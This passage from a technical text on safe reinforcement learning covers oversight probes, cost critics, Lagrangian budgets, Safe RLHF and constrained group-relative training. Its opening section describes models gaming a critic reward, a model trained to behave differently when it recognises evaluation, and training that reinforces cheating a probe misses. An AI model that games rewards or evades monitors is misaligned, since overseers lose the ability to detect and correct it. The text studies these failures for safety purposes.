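### Whether an unused reading is more trustworthy

A probe that plays no part in training has an advantage over a critic used as a reward, because training does not reward the model for raising the probe's reading. When researchers trained a language model with a frozen critic as the reward, the model learned to produce the short answers that the critic scored too highly.

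A reading can also be used in training without creating this incentive. Choi and colleagues subtract their probe's output from the reward as a baseline. The model writes two responses to each prompt, and the baseline for each response comes from the activations of the other. The model therefore can't increase a response's advantage by changing the probe's output on that response. They keep training the probe on recent responses, because its predictions would otherwise become outdated as the model changed. Using the probe's output as the reward would bring the incentive back.

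A reading can still shift during training that doesn't use it. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list, using an objective that didn't involve the value direction. That word had the highest reading of the options on 21% of trials before training, about chance level, and on 36.2% afterwards.

The change also appeared outside the lists. When Jiang and colleagues told some of these models to use their preferred word in variable names, the models wrote code with fewer comments, as they did when the researchers added the value direction. A variable's name doesn't affect whether a program works, so an overseer could mistake the effect of preference training for a better chance of success.

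In another test, Jiang and colleagues built a value direction for a larger model that other researchers had trained to behave differently when it recognised an evaluation. The readings were higher for prompts with signs of an evaluation than for ordinary prompts, but the original model showed almost no difference. A threshold set during evaluations might therefore be wrong in deployment.

The overseer's own decisions can also create pressure to evade a probe. Suppose a probe catches 90% of the runs in which a model cheats, and the overseer deletes those runs from the training data. The only cheating left is the kind the probe misses. If it earns reward, further training will reinforce it, even though the probe's output was never part of the reward.

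An unused reading is therefore safer from deliberate or accidental gaming, but no more likely to be accurate. Xu and colleagues note that probes may need refreshing when the policy changes substantially. An overseer can check whether a probe needs refreshing by comparing it with fresh rollouts from a random sample of states after each round of training. Eight rollouts from each of 100 states would be too few to check any single reading closely, but the 800 together would be enough to show whether the readings have become too high on average.

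## Limiting harm when there is no cost critic

An overseer can hold an agent to a cost budget without forecasting, because the budget limits the average cost, which the overseer can measure. If the delivery robot falls on 6 of 100 trips, its average cost is 0.06 per trip, which is over a budget of 0.04.

### Which limits need a forecast

The Lagrangian method raises a penalty while the agent is over its cost budget. It requires the average cost of recent episodes and a way to tell which actions to discourage, and the measured costs of whole episodes can provide both. These measurements are also enough to limit the share of episodes whose total cost exceeds a threshold, or the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes, although estimating these quantities takes more episodes.

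Judging an action before it does harm requires a prediction, which can come from a learned critic, a model of the environment or a rule written in advance, such as "stay off the stairs when the floor is wet". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns against confusing Lagrangian methods with a hard safety filter.

### Safe RLHF and its two critics

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied a cost budget to a language model. It built on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on scores that predict people's preferences. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model and a cost model. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

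A cost model scores a finished answer, whereas a cost critic estimates that score from the part written so far. Safe RLHF trained the language model with PPO, using critics to calculate a reward advantage and a cost advantage for each token. It adjusted the multiplier using a moving average of the cost model's scores, so the multiplier didn't depend on the cost critic.

After three rounds of training, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the answers more helpful. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed penalties in place of the learned multiplier, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well. They didn't test a version without critics, so the results don't show how much the critics contributed.

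Harmless answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones in the average. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 average 0, which meets the limit of 0 that Dai and colleagues used in the first round. They tightened the limit to −3 in later rounds.

Some successors kept this design and others moved away from it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also process images and estimates reward and cost advantages in the same way. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) cites as a drawback the memory and computation needed to train a reward model, a cost model and a language model, without counting the critics. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates text.

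### One constrained update without critics

Group-relative training can account for safety without setting a limit on harm. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) combines predicted scores for safety and other qualities into one reward using fixed weights, so safety does not count for more when harmful answers become too common.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, added a budget and a learned multiplier. For the delivery robot, one update would go as follows:

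1. The robot makes several trips from the same start. Suppose four trips earn 10, 10, 7 and 7, and the robot falls on the first, so the costs are 1, 0, 0 and 0.
2. The algorithm normalises the rewards by the group's mean and standard deviation, as in GRPO. The reward advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.
3. It does the same for the costs, which gives cost advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58.
4. It subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage. With λ = 1, the results are −0.73, +1.58, −0.42 and −0.42.
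5. It makes the actions of the second trip more likely and those of the other three less likely.
6. It compares the average cost with the budget. Here the average is 0.25 and the budget is 0.04, so λ rises.

Girgis and colleagues also rescale the weights on the reward and the costs to add up to 1. Their costs are 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so a budget of 0.01 allows a violation rate of 1%, and harmless episodes can't offset harmful ones as they can in Safe RLHF.

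### Normalising before or after combining

A simpler method would subtract the penalty from the reward and normalise the total. With λ = 1, the four trips would have totals of 9, 10, 7 and 7, and advantages of +0.58, +1.35, −0.96 and −0.96, so training would encourage the trip that ended in a fall.

Raising λ to 10 fixes this but has a side effect. The totals become 0, 10, 7 and 7, and their standard deviation rises from 1.30 to 3.67. Since the algorithm divides everything by that number, the effective weight of the normalised reward drops from 1.15 to 0.41. The effective weight of the cost is

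λσ_C/σ_S

where σ_C is the standard deviation of the costs in the group and σ_S that of the totals. A given λ can therefore have a strong effect in one group and a weak one in another. Girgis and colleagues identify this as the main fault of normalising the total, and they normalise reward and cost separately to avoid it.

They acknowledge that separate normalisation doesn't exactly preserve the original objective. One consequence is that the advantages don't reflect the size of a harm. If the fall in the example had a cost of 100 instead of 1, its advantage would still be +1.73. The size would affect training only through λ, which responds to the unnormalised average.

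The multiplier also no longer measures what Kushwaha and colleagues call the "price" of violating a constraint. With an ordinary Lagrangian, the delivery robot's two routes are equally attractive at λ = 33.3, which is the reward the robot gives up per fall avoided. With separate normalisation and large groups, this happens at about 4.6 if the robot takes the short route a third of the time, and at about 5.1 if it does so half the time. An overseer can still see whether λ is rising, but can't use its value to tell how much reward the robot would give up to avoid a given amount of harm.

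### Results on driving and mathematics

Girgis and colleagues compared both versions in a gridworld with lava and a battery that needed recharging. With separate normalisation, violation rates rose towards the permitted 1% as the agent used its budget. When the total was normalised, they fell almost to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small, so the agent was more cautious than the limit required. In a driving test, the same method produced too little caution, and the agent missed the target for staying on the drivable area even though the multiplier for that constraint came close to its maximum.

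The driving agent was a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. It had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each with a target of 99%. PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO and its critic with a learned multiplier, had the same constraints. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Measure | Group-relative, normalised separately | Group-relative, total normalised | PPO-Lagrangian |
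| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No at-fault collision, real scenes | 95.7 | 95.5 | 98.6 |
| No at-fault collision, synthetic scenes | 85.3 | 81.0 | 89.5 |
| On the drivable area, real scenes | 92.8 | 88.7 | 89.1 |
| On the drivable area, synthetic scenes | 83.0 | 78.4 | 81.2 |
| Progress along the route, real scenes | 79.6 | 86.8 | 72.1 |

No method met all three targets. The agent trained with a critic had the fewest collisions, but it also made the least progress, so more cautious driving could explain why it collided less.

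On school mathematics problems, the reward favoured short answers, and correctness was one of the constraints. A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 71.2% correctly when trained with the separately normalised method and 60.4% with PPO-Lagrangian. With 7 billion parameters, the two methods were almost equal, at 88.7% and 89.1%. Enforcing a limit on an average doesn't seem to require a critic, at least when violations are common enough for the groups to include both good and bad attempts.

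### A constraint measured at the last step

A critic can be a handicap when the cost arrives only at the end of a long episode. In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) trained a controller for a hybrid vehicle whose battery had to finish a 3,605-step trip near a target charge. They argue that a critic's bootstrapping errors compound over that many steps, while a group-relative method can put the measured result directly into every step's advantage.

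The method adds a penalty to the advantages of runs that miss the target and a bonus to those that meet it. It also sets a minimum for the divisor used to scale the advantages, so that tiny differences in return don't produce large updates. If that minimum were 1% of the average return, for example, four deliveries earning 7.01, 7, 7 and 7.01 would get advantages of about ±0.07 instead of ±1.

The method scored 75.4% on Rownak and colleagues' measure of sustained compliance, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian, and its return was within 3.7% of the calculated optimum. These results come from one task, whose constraint suits a method that learns from final outcomes. They also prove that a large enough penalty gives violating runs lower advantages on average than compliant ones. The proof requires at least one run of each kind in the batch, but when harm is rare, a batch may contain no violating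 runs.

### Sixty-four trips without a fall

If the delivery robot always takes the long route, its chance of completing 64 trips without a fall is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 0.53. Girgis and colleagues used 64 episodes per update in their gridworld, in eight groups of eight, with a budget of 0.01. An agent that broke a constraint in 1% of episodes would therefore have no violations in more than half of its updates. A group of eight would have no violations 92% of the time, in which case all its cost advantages would be 0 and a larger λ would make no difference.

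The multiplier can still work on average. With a budget of 0.01 and a learning rate of η, a batch without falls lowers λ by 0.01η, and a batch with one fall raises it by 0.0056η. Over many batches, the changes average out to zero when the robot's true risk is 0.01. But a single batch is weak evidence of that risk. A robot with a 4.6% risk of falling on each trip has a 5% chance of completing all 64 trips in a batch safely, so a batch without falls doesn't establish that the robot meets a budget of 0.04. Ruling out a risk above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 trips without a fall.

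A cost critic can pool data across batches. After 100 batches, it could have learned from 6,400 trips with about 64 falls, enough to estimate the long route's risk with a standard error of 0.0012, compared with 0.012 from one batch. It can also pool data from similar states, so a fall on one staircase raises the estimate for another. But the estimate will be out of date if the pooled data doesn't describe the current policy.

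The critic can also learn from trips that end safely. If the robot chooses its route by tossing a coin, its expected cost is 0.055 at the start and 0.10 once it has chosen the short route past the stairs. An accurate critic records that increase of 0.045 on every short-route trip, whether or not the robot falls. In a group comparison, however, a safe trip has the same cost on either route.

Pooling can't reveal a harm that never appears in the data. If no recorded trip includes a fall, a critic that fits the records perfectly outputs 0 for both routes. Someone has to produce examples of the harm in a setting where it does little damage. From the second round of Safe RLHF onward, researchers searched for prompts that made the model give harmful answers and added them to the training prompts.

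*SafeDojo* (2026) does this for robot arms. For each set of tasks, it uses 750 simulated runs with collisions and 750 without to train a network that predicts the chance of contact at each of the next eight control steps. The arm's policy then trains without a value function, inside a model that generates video of the predicted results of its actions. On the type of obstacle layout used in training, the policy completed tasks without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than the strongest competing method. On a different layout, it was only competitive with the best method that didn't use a video model.

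The method's multiplier depends on predicted contacts instead of measured ones. If the network fails to predict a kind of collision, that collision will affect neither the advantages nor the multiplier, so the method lacks the check that recorded costs provide. The cost of a run is the average over its 16 riskiest steps, with a budget of 0.2. A run with three certain contacts and no other risk has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the budget.

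### A cost critic kept only for oversight

Developers who train a policy without critics can still train a cost critic on the same episodes, purely for the overseer. This restores the overseer's ability to forecast harm partway through an episode. If the critic estimates the cost of individual actions, a shield can use those estimates to block harmful ones. Training the critic requires no extra episodes if the developers already measure costs, but it requires a second network, or at least a small probe, that has to keep running after deployment.

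The meaning of a cost forecast depends on its training target. The target in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) uses the lowest estimate among the next actions. Like the reachability estimates in some shields, this assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible from then on, which a policy trained for reward may not do. Taking the lowest estimate also reintroduces the bias towards underestimating cost. To forecast the cost of following the agent's current policy, an overseer should use the costs of that policy's recorded episodes as the target, or bootstrap from the action the policy takes next.

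Reusing a critic from training can cause a similar problem. In Safe RLHF, the cost critic's target included a penalty for drifting from the original language model. At the published setting, if the tokens in a 200-token answer had log probabilities averaging 0.1 higher than under the original model, the penalty would add 1 to the cost. A cost above 0 counts as harmful, so the penalty could make a harmless answer look harmful.

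Sometimes the only label is whether a whole episode was safe. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) trains a network to give each step a score between 0 and 1, so that the product of the scores is the probability that the episode has been safe so far. If that probability drops from 0.95 to 0.38 in one step, the step's score is 0.4, which marks it as the likely cause of the episode becoming unsafe. Low and Kumar used these scores as costs for PPO-Lagrangian and report that the agent performed nearly as well as one trained on the true constraints. The scores assess steps already taken, so an overseer would have to train a critic on them to get a forecast.

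Deliberately collecting examples of harm to train a critic can make its forecasts too high. Suppose half of the training episodes contain a collision, but only 1% of episodes in deployment do. If nothing else differs, an output of 0.9 corresponds to a real risk of about 8%. The overseer has to correct for this before setting a threshold.

Even a good critic raises many false alarms when harm is rare. If 1% of episodes are harmful, and the critic flags 90% of the harmful episodes and 5% of the rest, only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

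Adding a critic brings back several estimation errors. Its estimates can be wrong in unfamiliar situations, lag behind a changing policy, or stay flat while a language model makes a mistake. But these errors can't distort policy updates as long as training doesn't use the estimates. That protection weakens if the critic blocks actions during training, because the policy can then learn to propose actions whose risk the critic underestimates.

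Comparing forecasts with outcomes can reveal such errors, but this takes many trips when harm is rare. A simulator can supply those trips without injuring anyone, as long as it reproduces the conditions that make the robot fall.
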